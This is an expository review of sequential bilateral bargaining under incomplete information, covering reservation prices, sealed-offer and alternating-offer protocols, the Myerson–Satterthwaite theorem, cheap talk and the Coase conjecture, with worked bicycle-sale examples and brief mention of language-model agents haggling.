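# Sequential Bilateral Bargaining under Incomplete Information: Opponent Models and Indirect Negotiation

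## Two private limits and a sequence of offers

Sequential bilateral bargaining is negotiation between two parties who make offers over time until they agree or one gives up. House sales, wage talks and haggling over a used car all work this way. The parties bargain under incomplete information when neither knows the worst deal the other would accept. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1950s. Computer scientists later wrote programs that bargain, and researchers now have large language models haggle with one another over second-hand goods.

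Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* that such a situation is awkward because both parties gain from a deal but disagree about its terms. Suppose a seller will accept no less than 40 dollars for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 70. These figures are their reservation prices, or limits, and the prices from 40 to 70 form the zone of possible agreement. The difference between the limits, 30 dollars, is the surplus, which economists also call the gains from trade. A deal at 55 gives each side 15, while a deal at 65 gives the seller 25 and the buyer 5. The price changes how the two sides divide the surplus but not its size, and if they fail to agree, they lose all of it.

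Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) write this in symbols in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. With a seller's limit *s*, a buyer's limit *b* and a price *p*, the seller's share of the surplus is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*), the buyer's is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*), and the two add up to one. They also require individual rationality, meaning that neither side accepts a deal worse for it than walking away, so the seller turns down 39 and the buyer turns down 71. If the buyer's limit were 35, there would be no zone, and the right outcome would be no sale.

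Anyone who knew both limits would know that the bicycle should change hands, but the seller knows only the 40 and the buyer only the 70. Each has some idea of the other's limit, which theorists represent as a probability distribution, and neither can be sure that a zone of agreement exists.

### Why the limits stay hidden, and how a good deal fails

If both sides name their limits and meet in the middle, each can gain by lying. Weber illustrates this in *Strategic Decision-Making*, a set of course notes from the Kellogg School of Management. Suppose the buyer says, truthfully and convincingly, that it can pay at most 70. The seller, whose real limit is 40, can claim a limit of 60 and propose to split the difference. The price is then 65, the seller gets 25 of the 30 in surplus, and the buyer will probably never find out. An honest seller runs the same risk from a buyer who claims to have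 only 50. Each side therefore has reason to misstate its limit and to doubt what the other says. Muthoo makes the same point with a house whose quality only the owner knows. The owner of a good house can't persuade a buyer by saying that it is good, because the owner of a bad one would say so too.

Caution of this kind can prevent a deal. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives two reasons. One is that a side which does not know the other's limit may make an offer the other finds unacceptable. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 110, and can name only one price. A price *p* in that range sells with probability (110 − *p*)/60, and a sale brings the seller a gain of *p* − 40. The seller's expected gain is the product of the two, which is largest at *p* = 75, where it is about 20.4. The buyer's limit is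 70, so the buyer refuses, and the pair lose a sale worth 30 to them even though the seller reasoned correctly.

The other reason is that a side may refuse an offer it could accept, hoping for a better one. Suppose the seller asks 62 and the buyer, who would gain 8 by accepting, holds out for 50. If the seller takes the refusal to mean that the buyer cannot afford 62, and sells elsewhere or gives up, both lose again.

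*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000), a survey of the economic theory, attributes strikes and long lawsuits to private information. The parties have to learn about each other before they can find suitable terms, and the incentive to misrepresent makes learning slow and expensive. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can capture every gain from trade when the sides are unsure whether one exists, so better manners or more skill would not entirely solve the problem.

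### Three protocols

A protocol is the set of rules that determines who may offer what and when, and how the bargaining ends. Most of the research uses one of three protocols.

Under **alternating offers** the sides take turns. The seller asks 90, the buyer counters with 30, the seller comes down to 74, the buyer goes up to 46, the seller tries 60 and the buyer accepts. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues built for language models, the seller posts a list price, the buyer answers, and the turns continue until somebody accepts, somebody quits or ten rounds have passed. Muthoo observes that if the sides lost nothing by haggling, each could repeat its favourite price for ever. The bicycle would stay unsold, with the seller demanding 69 and the buyer offering 41. Theorists therefore usually reduce the value of a delayed deal with a discount factor, a number a little below one that multiplies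 every gain once for each round that passes.

Bargaining models often have the seller make all the offers while the buyer only accepts or refuses. Wolitzky explains that this simplification is used because, when both sides have private limits and both make offers, there are a great many equilibria and the theory loses most of its power to predict. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies, with beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, such that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

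In the **sealed-offer game**, buyer and seller each submit one price at the same moment. Under the rule in *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), they trade if and only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and the price is halfway between the two. If both wrote down their limits, 70 and 40, they would trade at 55. But a buyer who expects the seller to write 40 does better to bid 50 and pay 45, and the seller can reason the same way. If the buyer bids 50 and the seller asks 60, they don't trade and can't try again. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) found that in equilibrium each side's offer in this game depends on its own limit and on its estimate of the other's, which it has to form before either has made an offer.

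The **Nash demand game** removes the private limits. It comes from John Nash's attempt to model negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which each player picks a move and nobody can enforce a promise. The idea appears in Nash (1950), *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a RAND paper that *Econometrica* published in 1953. Both players know the sum to be divided, say 30, and each demands a part of it without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 30 or less, both players get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Demands of 18 and 12 therefore succeed, 18 and 15 fail, and 12 and 12 succeed but leave 6 unclaimed. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2024) has the same two players repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds and shows each one the other's demand after every round.

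In the demand game, each player knows that a deal is possible but not how much the other will ask for. Success in the game is evidence that two players can coordinate, but weaker evidence that a buyer and a seller can find a zone of possible agreement without knowing each other's limits.

### Talk and offers

In direct bargaining, two bargainers make offers and also discuss their limits, preferences or reasons. In indirect negotiation, they can learn about each other only from the offers and their outcomes. Guy and colleagues use "indirect negotiation" for players who never communicate and who adjust to each other by observing past demands. Much earlier, Schelling (1956) distinguished explicit from tacit bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining*.

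An offer is more credible than a statement because the other side can accept it. A buyer who offers 60 may have to pay 60, so a seller who trusts the buyer to be rational can conclude that the buyer's limit is at least 60. The same buyer can say that 50 is the absolute maximum without being held to it. Still, an offer is only a rough guide to the buyer's limit. A bid of 30 may come from a buyer with a limit of 35 or from a stubborn one with a limit of 70, and Weber recommends a tough opening because the other side cannot tell which it is facing. The buyer can also say things that a price cannot convey, such as that they would collect the bicycle today or care more about the lock than about five dollars.

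A bargainer that never states its limit can still reveal it through its offers. If a buyer always opened at half its limit and never walked away from a profitable price, a seller who knew this would double the opening bid to find the limit and push the price up towards it. Weber's answer is that a bargainer must sometimes be willing to walk away from a deal that would have benefited it, which protects its secret but loses some surplus. Guy and colleagues cite as an advantage of their method that the players exchange no private data. This is literally true, but a player's demands still reveal something about its preferences.

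Offers are hard to separate from messages in free conversation. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price somebody mentions may be a firm offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Their software agents therefore make binding offers with one command and send messages with another, so a researcher can remove the messages, keep the offers and see what changes.

A *direct mechanism* is a rule that determines, from the limit each side reports, whether they trade and who pays what. It differs from direct bargaining in that the sides need not talk to each other. Ausubel and colleagues use direct mechanisms in proofs, because whatever holds for every such rule under which honest reporting is in each side's interest also holds for the equilibria of any bargaining game, whether or not the sides talk.

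Each side updates its beliefs with what it learns through either channel. Its prior belief is the probability distribution it holds over the other's limit before the bargaining starts. After an offer or a refusal, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the limits that make what it saw more likely, and the resulting distribution is its posterior belief. An opponent model is an agent's working estimate of the other side's limit, preferences or way of responding. The seller whose price of 75 failed had a poor opponent model. With a second chance it could lower its price, provided it did not mistake a bluff for a low limit.

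### What counts as success

The agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, is easy to count but can be misleading. In the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues drew up, about 35 percent of the pairs have no zone of possible agreement, so any deal between them leaves at least one side worse off than walking away. Researchers who know both sides' limits get a better measure by counting only the pairs in which both sides could gain.

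Efficiency is the share of the available surplus that the parties realise, after any loss from delay. An outcome also divides the surplus between the parties. The table shows four outcomes for the bicycle, assuming that each round of delay destroys a tenth of the remaining surplus.

| Outcome | Deal? | Efficiency | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 in round one | yes | 100% | 15 | 15 |
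| 68 in round one | yes | 100% | 28 | 2 |
| 55 in round five | yes | 66% | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| No agreement | no | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The agreement rate counts the first three rows equally. If 98 of a hundred such pairs settle in round five, the agreement rate is 98 percent and the efficiency is about 64 percent. If 80 settle at once and 20 never do, both figures are 80 percent, so the second group ends up with more despite agreeing less often.

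Weber's classroom records show that a high agreement rate is weak evidence of good bargaining. From 1987 to 2016, students played buyers and sellers in a role-play called the Salty Dog. Sellers had limits of 1,900 or 2,900 dollars, and buyers had limits of 4,100 or 5,100. At least 97 percent reached a deal in each of the four pairings, but sellers with the higher limit got higher prices on average. Against buyers with a limit of 4,100, they averaged 3,502 dollars, while sellers with the lower limit averaged 3,330. Weber finds this hard to reconcile with good bargaining. If practically everyone agrees anyway, a seller with a limit of 1,900 could act as though it were 2,900 and get the higher price.

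In that exercise, a seller could get a higher price but a smaller share of the surplus. A seller with the low limit who met a buyer with the low limit took about 65 percent of the pair's surplus at the average price of 3,330. A seller with the high limit who met a buyer with the high limit got 3,723 but only about 37 percent of the surplus.

### The evidence and the question put to it

Five kinds of evidence bear on such bargaining. Equilibrium theory derives what rational players would do. Simulations run programmed agents against each other, and their results depend on which opponents the programmer chose. In laboratory experiments with people, the experimenter usually assigns the limits and so knows how much surplus was available. Market records involve real stakes but don't include the limits, so the research in VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations*, which draws on several hundred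 thousand bargaining sequences over used cars, has to estimate buyers' and sellers' values before it can calculate how many worthwhile trades fell through. Experiments with language-model agents combine assigned limits with a full log of offers and messages, but it is uncertain whether people would behave the same way. With each kind of evidence, one can ask whether offers alone do as well as offers with talk, and whether a side that models its opponent reaches more or better deals than a side that does not.

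## Theory: one round of sealed offers

The sealed-offer game with a midpoint price takes only a little calculus to solve in the simplest case that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed. In that case, the buyer's limit *v* and the seller's limit *c* are independent, each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and both players know this. If 1 stands for 100 dollars, the limits of 40 and 70 dollars in the previous section's bicycle example become 0.4 and 0.7.

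### Why both sides shade their offers

Suppose the seller always asks its limit. If a buyer with a limit of 70 dollars also bids its limit, it would trade with 70 percent of sellers at an average price of 52.50 dollars, for an expected gain of 12.25 dollars.

If the buyer bids 69 instead, it pays 50 cents less in every trade that still goes through, which saves about 35 cents on average. It loses only the trades with sellers whose limits are between 69 and 70, which would have gained it almost nothing. Each further dollar of shading saves a little less and loses more valuable trades. The two effects balance at a bid of 46.67, where bidding one dollar less would save 50 cents in 47 percent of cases and lose a trade worth 23 dollars in 1 percent. The expected gain at that bid is 16.33, a third more than from bidding honestly.

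For the same reason, the seller gains by asking for more than its limit, so each player faces shaded offers. In equilibrium, each player's shading rule is a best reply to the other's.

To find such a pair, suppose the seller's asks are spread evenly from some lowest ask *A* upwards. A buyer who bids *x* trades with a probability proportional to *x* − *A*. The asks it trades against average (*A* + *x*)/2, so the average price is 3*x*/4 + *A*/4. The buyer therefore maximises

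(*x* − *A*)(*v* − 3*x*/4 − *A*/4),

and setting the derivative to zero gives *x* = 2*v*/3 + *A*/3. If the bids are spread evenly up to some highest bid *B*, a seller who asks *y* likewise maximises

(*B* − *y*)(3*y*/4 + *B*/4 − *c*),

which gives *y* = 2*c*/3 + *B*/3. Both rules are straight lines, so evenly spread limits do produce evenly spread offers, as the calculation supposed. The lowest ask comes from a seller with *c* = 0, so *A* = *B*/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with *v* = 1, so *B* = 2/3 + *A*/3. The solution is *A* = 1/4 and *B* = 3/4, and the equilibrium offers are

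bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12, ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

The bid reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

For the bicycle, the buyer with a limit of 70 bids 55, the seller with a limit of 40 asks 51.67, and they trade at 53.33. Had the seller's limit been 50, it would have asked 58.33, and they would have failed to trade despite a possible gain of 20 dollars. Ausubel and colleagues point out that players misstate their limits more when they are more likely to trade. A buyer with a limit of 100 bids 75, which is 25 below its limit, while a buyer with a limit of 40 bids 35, only 5 below. No seller asks less than 25 and no buyer bids more than 75, so buyers with limits below 25 and sellers with limits above 75 never trade.

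### What the shading costs

If every pair with something to gain traded, the expected surplus would be 1/6. This is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, because the gap *d* = *v* − *c* has density 1 − *d* for positive values. In the equilibrium, only pairs with a gap of at least 1/4 trade, so the expected surplus is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. The players therefore realise 27/32 of the possible surplus, or about 84 percent.

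Half of all pairs have a zone of possible agreement, but only 9/32 of all pairs trade, so 44 percent of the worthwhile deals fail. These deals have the smallest surplus, so they account for only 16 percent of the total.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A 16 percent loss invites the question of whether a better procedure could avoid it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none could avoid it entirely. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, under these conditions:

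- Each side knows its own limit. The two limits are independent, and each has a positive probability density over an interval.
- The two intervals overlap, so that neither side can be sure in advance whether a deal is worthwhile.
- Both sides are risk neutral, and a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not they hold the object.
- Nobody outside puts in money.
- Taking part is voluntary, in the sense that a player who knows its own limit never expects to lose by it.

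Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's. The result depends on the last condition. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found procedures that were efficient and needed no subsidy, but a trader who knew its own limit could expect to do worse by taking part than by staying out.

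Ausubel and colleagues give a proof in which a mediator asks the buyer and seller for their limits and, to encourage honest reports, gives each of them the whole gain from the trade. If the buyer reports 70 dollars and the seller reports 40, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 70, so each gains 30. Neither has any reason to lie, since a false report cannot improve the price and can only cause a bad trade or prevent a good one. But the buyer's payment is 30 dollars less than the seller receives, so the mediator has to cover the difference.

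The mediator could try to recover the money through entry fees. The buyer with the lowest possible limit and the seller with the highest are the most reluctant to take part, so the fees can't exceed what these two would pay. When both limits run from 0 to 1, these two expect to gain nothing, so the fees must be zero. The shortfall is then the entire expected surplus of 1/6, which matches the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate for this case. When the intervals overlap only in part, the mediator can collect some money, but never enough to cover the shortfall.

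A different payment scheme would not help. Once the rule for who trades is fixed, keeping players honest determines how fast a player's expected gain must rise or fall with its limit. Under any two schemes that keep players honest and produce the same trades, each side's expected gains therefore differ only by a constant, which amounts to an entry fee.

The theorem's conclusion can fail when its conditions are not met. If every seller's limit is below 40 and every buyer's above 60, a fixed price of 50 captures all the surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's either 0 or 3. Only a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3 can gain from trading, and the rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" lets exactly that pair trade. The example no longer works if the values in between have any probability, however small.

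### Why the bound covers every protocol

Because nobody could check every possible bargaining procedure one by one, Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle. It states that any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent direct mechanism in which both sides report their limits honestly.

In an equilibrium, each player has a plan that specifies, for every limit it might have, what it will offer and say, how it will react to the other's remarks, and when it will give up. The players could instead report their limits in confidence to a mediator who knows both plans, works out how the bargaining would have gone, and imposes that result. If a buyer with a limit of 70 could gain by reporting 50, it could also have gained in the original game by following the plan of a buyer with a limit of 50, so the original plans would not have been an equilibrium.

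For the sealed-offer game, the equivalent mechanism has the players trade when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, at a price of (*v* + *c* + 0.5)/3. Reports of 70 and 40 dollars again give a price of 53.33 dollars. The mediator already shades the offers for the players, so they have no reason to shade their reports.

The bound applies to bargaining with talk, since the plans may include anything the players say, and to bargaining over many rounds. Ausubel and colleagues show that, if both sides discount the future at the same rate, the proof can treat a certain deal that delay has reduced to 90 percent of its value as an immediate deal with a 90 percent chance of happening. Delay can signal a player's limit, but the surplus it uses up counts as a loss.

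For limits spread evenly from 0 to 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in any equilibrium of any voluntary game, the average gap between the limits of the pairs who trade must be at least 1/2. If all worthwhile trades took place, the average gap would be only 1/3, so some trades must be given up. Giving up those with the smallest gaps loses the least total gain. If only pairs with a gap of at least *g* trade, their average gap is *g* + (1 − *g*)/3, which equals 1/2 when *g* = 1/4. These are exactly the trades made in the linear equilibrium. One round of silent, simultaneous offers is therefore as efficient as any protocol can be, and adding talk cannot improve it. Myerson and Satterthwaite establish this for the uniform case and do not claim it for other distributions.

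### What talk can still change

The 84 percent figure applies to only one equilibrium of the sealed-offer game. In another, both players expect a price of 50. Buyers whose value is at least 50 bid 50 and the rest bid 0, while sellers whose cost is at most 50 ask 50 and the rest ask 100. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a third equilibrium, every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 100, so nobody trades.

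| Outcome, with limits uniform on 0 to 1 | Who trades | Efficiency | Share of worthwhile deals made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade (needs a subsidy) | *v* above *c* | 100% | 100% |
| Linear equilibrium | *v* at least *c* + 1/4 | 84% | 56% |
| Both expect a price of 1/2 | *v* at least 1/2, *c* at most 1/2 | 75% | 50% |
| Both make impossible offers | nobody | 0% | 0% |

Two players who could talk beforehand might agree on which of these equilibria to play. If one said "let's both write 50" and the other agreed, neither would have a reason to write anything else. A buyer with a limit of 52 and a seller with a limit of 48 would then trade, which they never do in the linear equilibrium. However, a buyer with a limit of 45 and a seller with a limit of 5 would lose a deal worth 40. The agreement would lower the expected surplus compared with the linear equilibrium, but it would save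 most of the surplus if the players would otherwise have played the equilibrium in the last row of the table.

Some players also have a motive to propose another way of settling the price. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that, in the linear equilibrium, there is a 7/16 chance that at least one player knows from its own limit that no trade will happen. A buyer with a limit of 20, for example, knows this and so has nothing to lose by making such a proposal.

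Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, studied cheap talk, the economists' name for statements that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and can't be checked. A buyer who professes little interest may get a better price, but the seller may also decide not to bother. A buyer with a limit of 30 can take that risk more easily than one with a limit of 90, so the seller can learn something from the remark even though any buyer is free to make it. Such talk affects which pairs bargain seriously, and so who trades. Matthews and Postlewaite (1989), in *Pre-play communication in two-person sealed-bid double auctions*, studied talk before the same kind of sealed-offer game.

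Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when a listener should believe such statements. In their example, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and an applicant knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has good reason to tell the truth, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able. A buyer who talks about its limit is usually in the second position, because it wants the seller to think the limit is low whatever it really is. Farrell and Rabin add that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, because a speaker who is ignored has no reason to say anything informative. They conclude that cheap talk often matters but does not generally lead to efficiency.

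In theory, talk is less useful under a different protocol. In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) study a game in which the two sides exchange messages for as many rounds as they like, then the seller posts a price and the buyer accepts or rejects it. They prove that, with a single good, any equilibrium in which the messages convey information can be replaced by one in which they convey none and each side earns the same as before.

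Their example shows how talk can fail even when it would benefit both sides. The buyer's limit is 100 dollars with probability 5 percent, 50 with probability 30 percent and 10 with probability 65 percent. The seller's limit is 40 with probability 40 percent and 0 with probability 60 percent. Without talk, the seller always posts 50, and the expected gains are 11.90 for the seller and 2.50 for the buyer. If the buyer truthfully said "B" when its limit was 50 and "A" otherwise, the seller's best price after "B" would be 50. After "A", it would be 100 for a seller with a limit of 40 and 10 for a seller with a limit of 0. Every worthwhile trade would then take place, and the expected gains would rise to 15.60 for the seller and 2.70 for the buyer. But a buyer with a limit of 50 gains nothing by saying "B", while saying "A" gives it a 60 percent chance of paying only 10. It would therefore say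 "A", and because the seller foresees this, the code is useless.

This differs from the sealed-offer game because of who sets the price. A seller who posts a price has one best price given its beliefs, ties aside, so every buyer will send whichever message makes that price lowest. In the sealed-offer game, both sides make offers, so each side's best offer depends on what it expects the other to offer, and talk can change those expectations.

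Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser find that talk becomes useful again once there is something besides the price to discuss. In their example, a dealer has one car, red or blue, that cost 30 dollars. Half the buyers are enthusiasts, who would pay 48 for their favourite colour and 46 for the other. The rest would pay 40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. If nobody talks, the dealer charges 46 and sells only to the enthusiasts. If buyers first name their favourite colour, the dealer drops the price to 40 whenever the car matches, because every such buyer should then accept. The dealer's expected profit rises from 8 to 9 and the buyer's expected gain from 0.50 to 2, and no buyer does better by naming the wrong colour. Talk can also help when there are several goods, several units of one good, or repeated dealings, and in theory it helps least when only the price is being negotiated.

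The results differ when traders can prove their statements. For example, a buyer who can show a bank's written lending limit is in a better position than one who only mentions it. *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021) studies communication in rounds and shows that if further rounds stop helping after some finite number, the players have reached an efficient outcome. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe work on bilateral trade with verifiable disclosure that reaches full efficiency.

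### When a deal is certain to be worthwhile

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem depends on the parties being unsure whether a zone of agreement exists. In many disputes, they know that one does. Two heirs dividing an estate may both know that a settlement beats going to court, while neither knows how bad court would be for the other. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) studies such disputes. Both players know what each possible agreement is worth to each of them, and the only private information is what each would get if they failed to agree.

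Efficiency is easy to achieve if both players would accept half, because a rule that always splits the sum equally then always produces an agreement. Van Damme and Lang prove that efficient rules can't do much more than this. Suppose the frontier is linear, meaning that one player's gain always reduces the other's payoff at a constant rate, as when they divide money, and that every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible. Then under any efficient rule, a player's expected payoff doesn't depend on its private disagreement payoff.

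When the two secrets are independent, every type of a player must get the same share, because if claiming a good alternative earned a larger one, every player would claim it. This is less obvious when the secrets are related, because a player might then use its own situation to judge whether the other's claim is plausible. The proof treats the reports as moves in a game. An efficient rule always distributes the full amount, so whatever one player gains the other loses. In such a game each player can guarantee itself a certain value, and the two values add up to the full amount. No type of either player will accept less than that player's value, and none can get more without leaving the other player below its value, so all types of a player get the same share.

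This contradicts the familiar advice in Fisher and Ury's *Getting to Yes* that negotiators should improve their best alternative to an agreement because a better alternative gives them more power. The advice is sound when the other side can see the alternative, but van Damme and Lang show that a private alternative can affect the division only if bargaining sometimes breaks down. Players who want to be sure of agreement need not reveal anything about their alternatives. The result can fail with three players, with non-linear frontiers or when the players have too little money to compensate each other.

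### What the theory takes for granted

All these results require each player to know the distribution of the other's limit, to know that the other knows the distribution of its own, and so on. The equilibrium offers are sensitive to errors in this knowledge. In the derivation above, the seller asks 2*c*/3 + *B*/3, where *B* is the highest bid it expects. If the bicycle's seller wrongly believed that bids ran up to 90 dollars instead of 75, it would ask 56.67 dollars. That is more than the buyer's bid of 55, so this modest error in the seller's opponent model would lose the sale.

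A rule that did not depend on beliefs would have to be much cruder. As *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) recounts, Hagerty and Rogerson showed in 1987 that only a posted price makes honesty best whatever the other side does and ensures that nobody ever loses by a trade. The two sides do not set this price; they only accept or reject it. In the uniform case the best posted price is 1/2, with an efficiency of 75 percent, so doing without beliefs lowers efficiency by about nine points.

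Other assumptions also matter. Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade may be possible when the limits are correlated. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) find that it can also be possible when the value of money to a player depends on whether it owns the good, provided that utility does not respond too strongly to private information. But trade can fail completely when the buyer's value depends on something only the seller knows. Suppose only the seller knows a car's quality, its value to the seller is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer values it at one and a half times that amount. Every car ought to change hands, yet Ausubel and colleagues show that no voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism produces any trade.

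The theory also assumes that everyone calculates correctly and lies whenever lying benefits them. *(In)efficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) examines a sealed-offer game in which each side has two possible limits and a fully efficient equilibrium can exist. In theory, full efficiency is impossible if some traders naively offer their true limits, but in the experiment, efficiency was no lower with such traders present. Farrell and Rabin mention an experiment in which people who could talk exceeded the Myerson–Satterthwaite bound, and they suspect that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

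Finally, the sealed-offer game requires players to walk away from deals they know to be good. Ausubel and colleagues put the chance of this at 7/32. For example, a seller with a limit of 50 who asks 58.33 and sees a bid of 55 can infer that the buyer's limit is 70, and that they are giving up a joint gain of 20 dollars. The rules forbid a second attempt, but outside a laboratory one of them would probably contact the other to try again. If both expected that, they would have made different offers.

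## Theory: repeated offers, delay and what a refusal reveals

A player who can make a second offer must consider it before making the first. If both players' limits are known, this foresight leads to immediate agreement. Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that when two players take turns making offers, with no last round, there is only one equilibrium in which neither relies on a threat it would not carry out, and in that equilibrium the first offer is accepted.

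Let *x* be the share of the surplus that the proposer gets and *δ* the discount factor. A player who refuses becomes the proposer one round later, when the share *x* is worth only *δx* today. The first proposer therefore has to leave the other player *δx*, which gives *x* = 1 − *δx*, or *x* = 1/(1 + *δ*). In the bicycle example, with a seller's limit of 40 dollars, a buyer's limit of 70 and a discount factor of 0.9, the seller asks 55.79 and gains 15.79. The buyer accepts the remaining 14.21 because refusing and proposing in the next round would be worth the same today. Delay would only shrink the surplus, although language-model agents often take too many rounds. To explain why rational players would haggle, theorists turned to models in which limits are private.

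### What a seller learns from a refusal

Suppose the seller's cost is 0, as both sides know, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the seller makes offers. If it can name just one price, it asks 0.5, sells half the time and expects to earn 0.25. Now suppose it can name a second price if the buyer refuses the first, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9.

Buyers with limits above some cut-off *k* will accept the first price, and the rest will refuse. After a refusal, the seller infers by Bayes' rule that the limit is evenly spread from 0 to *k*, so its best second price is *k*/2. A buyer exactly at the cut-off must gain as much from accepting the first price *p* as from waiting:

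*k* − *p* = 0.9(*k* − *k*/2), which gives *p* = 0.55*k*.

The seller makes a sale in the first round with probability 1 − *k* and in the second with probability *k*/2. Its expected gain is

0.55*k*(1 − *k*) + 0.9(*k*/2)² = 0.55*k* − 0.325*k*²,

which is largest at *k* = 0.55/0.65 = 0.846. The seller therefore asks 0.465 and then 0.423, buyers with limits above 0.846 accept at once, and the seller expects to earn 0.233. The same figures follow from a formula for any number of rounds, due to Sobel and Takahashi, that Cramton (1984) reproduces in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information: An Infinite-Horizon Model with Two-Sided Uncertainty*.

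The chance to make a second offer lowers the seller's earnings because the seller can't promise not to use it. Half of the buyers would pay 0.5 if they believed it was final, but because they expect a lower price to follow, only those with limits above 0.909 would.

Total surplus still rises. With one final price, every buyer with a value above 0.5 trades, and the expected surplus is (1 − 0.5²)/2 = 0.375. With two prices, first-round sales contribute (1 − 0.846²)/2 = 0.142 and second-round sales contribute 0.9(0.846² − 0.423²)/2 = 0.242, for a total of 0.384. The buyer's expected gain rises from 0.125 to 0.151.

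If 1 stands for $100, a buyer with a limit of $70 refuses the opening price of $46.54 even though it would gain $23.46 by accepting. It expects to pay $42.31 in the next round, and that deal is worth $24.92 to it now. A seller who took the refusal as proof that the buyer's limit was below $46.54 would cut its price to $23.27. Even if no buyer anticipated the cut, this mistake would cost the seller about a fifth of what it could still expect to earn. To interpret a refusal correctly, the seller needs to estimate both the buyer's limit and the price the buyer is waiting for.

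### The Coase conjecture

With no last round, the seller lowers its price after each refusal, and the buyer decides each time whether to accept or wait. Ausubel and colleagues give the solution for buyer limits spread evenly from 0 to 1. If *h* is the highest limit the buyer could still have and *s* is the square root of 1 − *δ*, the seller asks *sh*/(1 + *s*), and buyers with limits above *h*/(1 + *s*) accept. After a refusal, *h* falls to *h*/(1 + *s*) and the same rule applies.

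| Offers the seller can make | First price | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 75% |
| Two, *δ* = 0.9 | 0.465 | 0.233 | 0.151 | 77% |
| Unlimited, *δ* = 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.120 | 0.320 | 88% |
| Unlimited, *δ* = 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.432 | 95% |

Shorter rounds bring the discount factor closer to one, and the seller loses nearly all its bargaining power even though it makes every offer. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a seller who can change its price weekly opens at 4.2 percent of the highest possible limit, and one who can change it daily opens at 1.63 percent.

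*Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1985) describes a supplier of mineral water who stands at the spring and can change the price at will. The supplier can't run quickly down the list of customers and charge each of them the most they would pay, because customers who know that the price is about to fall will wait. Ronald Coase suggested in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would face this problem. The mathematics is the same whether a seller faces many buyers with different limits or one buyer whose limit it doesn't know.

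Gul and colleagues prove the conjecture most cleanly when even the lowest possible limit is above the seller's cost. Given a technical condition on the distribution near its lower end, there is almost always a single equilibrium path, and bargaining ends after a finite number of offers. In their example, half the buyers would pay 3, the other half would pay 1, the cost is 0 and the discount factor is one half. The seller asks 2 and then 1. A buyer with a limit of 3 gains 1 by accepting the first price or 2 by waiting a round for the second, and discounting makes these gains equal. The seller earns 1.25 per buyer, compared with 1.50 if it could commit to always charging 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first price drops to 1.20. The seller still needs only two rounds, however short they are, so the loss from delay disappears as rounds get shorter.

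When some buyers have limits barely above the seller's cost, many equilibria are possible. *Foundations of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (1986), the published version of the paper, verifies the conjecture for stationary strategies, in which a buyer's decision depends on the current price and not on earlier ones. Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1989 that without this restriction, a seller who can make offers frequently can earn almost as much as with one final price. The seller opens near 0.5 and lowers the price very slowly. If it departs from this schedule, buyers expect prices to collapse as Coase predicted, and they wait. The seller prefers slow sales to that collapse, so buyers have reason to believe that it will keep to the schedule. Ausubel and colleagues argue that economists should not rule out such equilibria by assumption, because a restriction to stationary strategies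 removes many of the effects that make repeated interaction worth studying.

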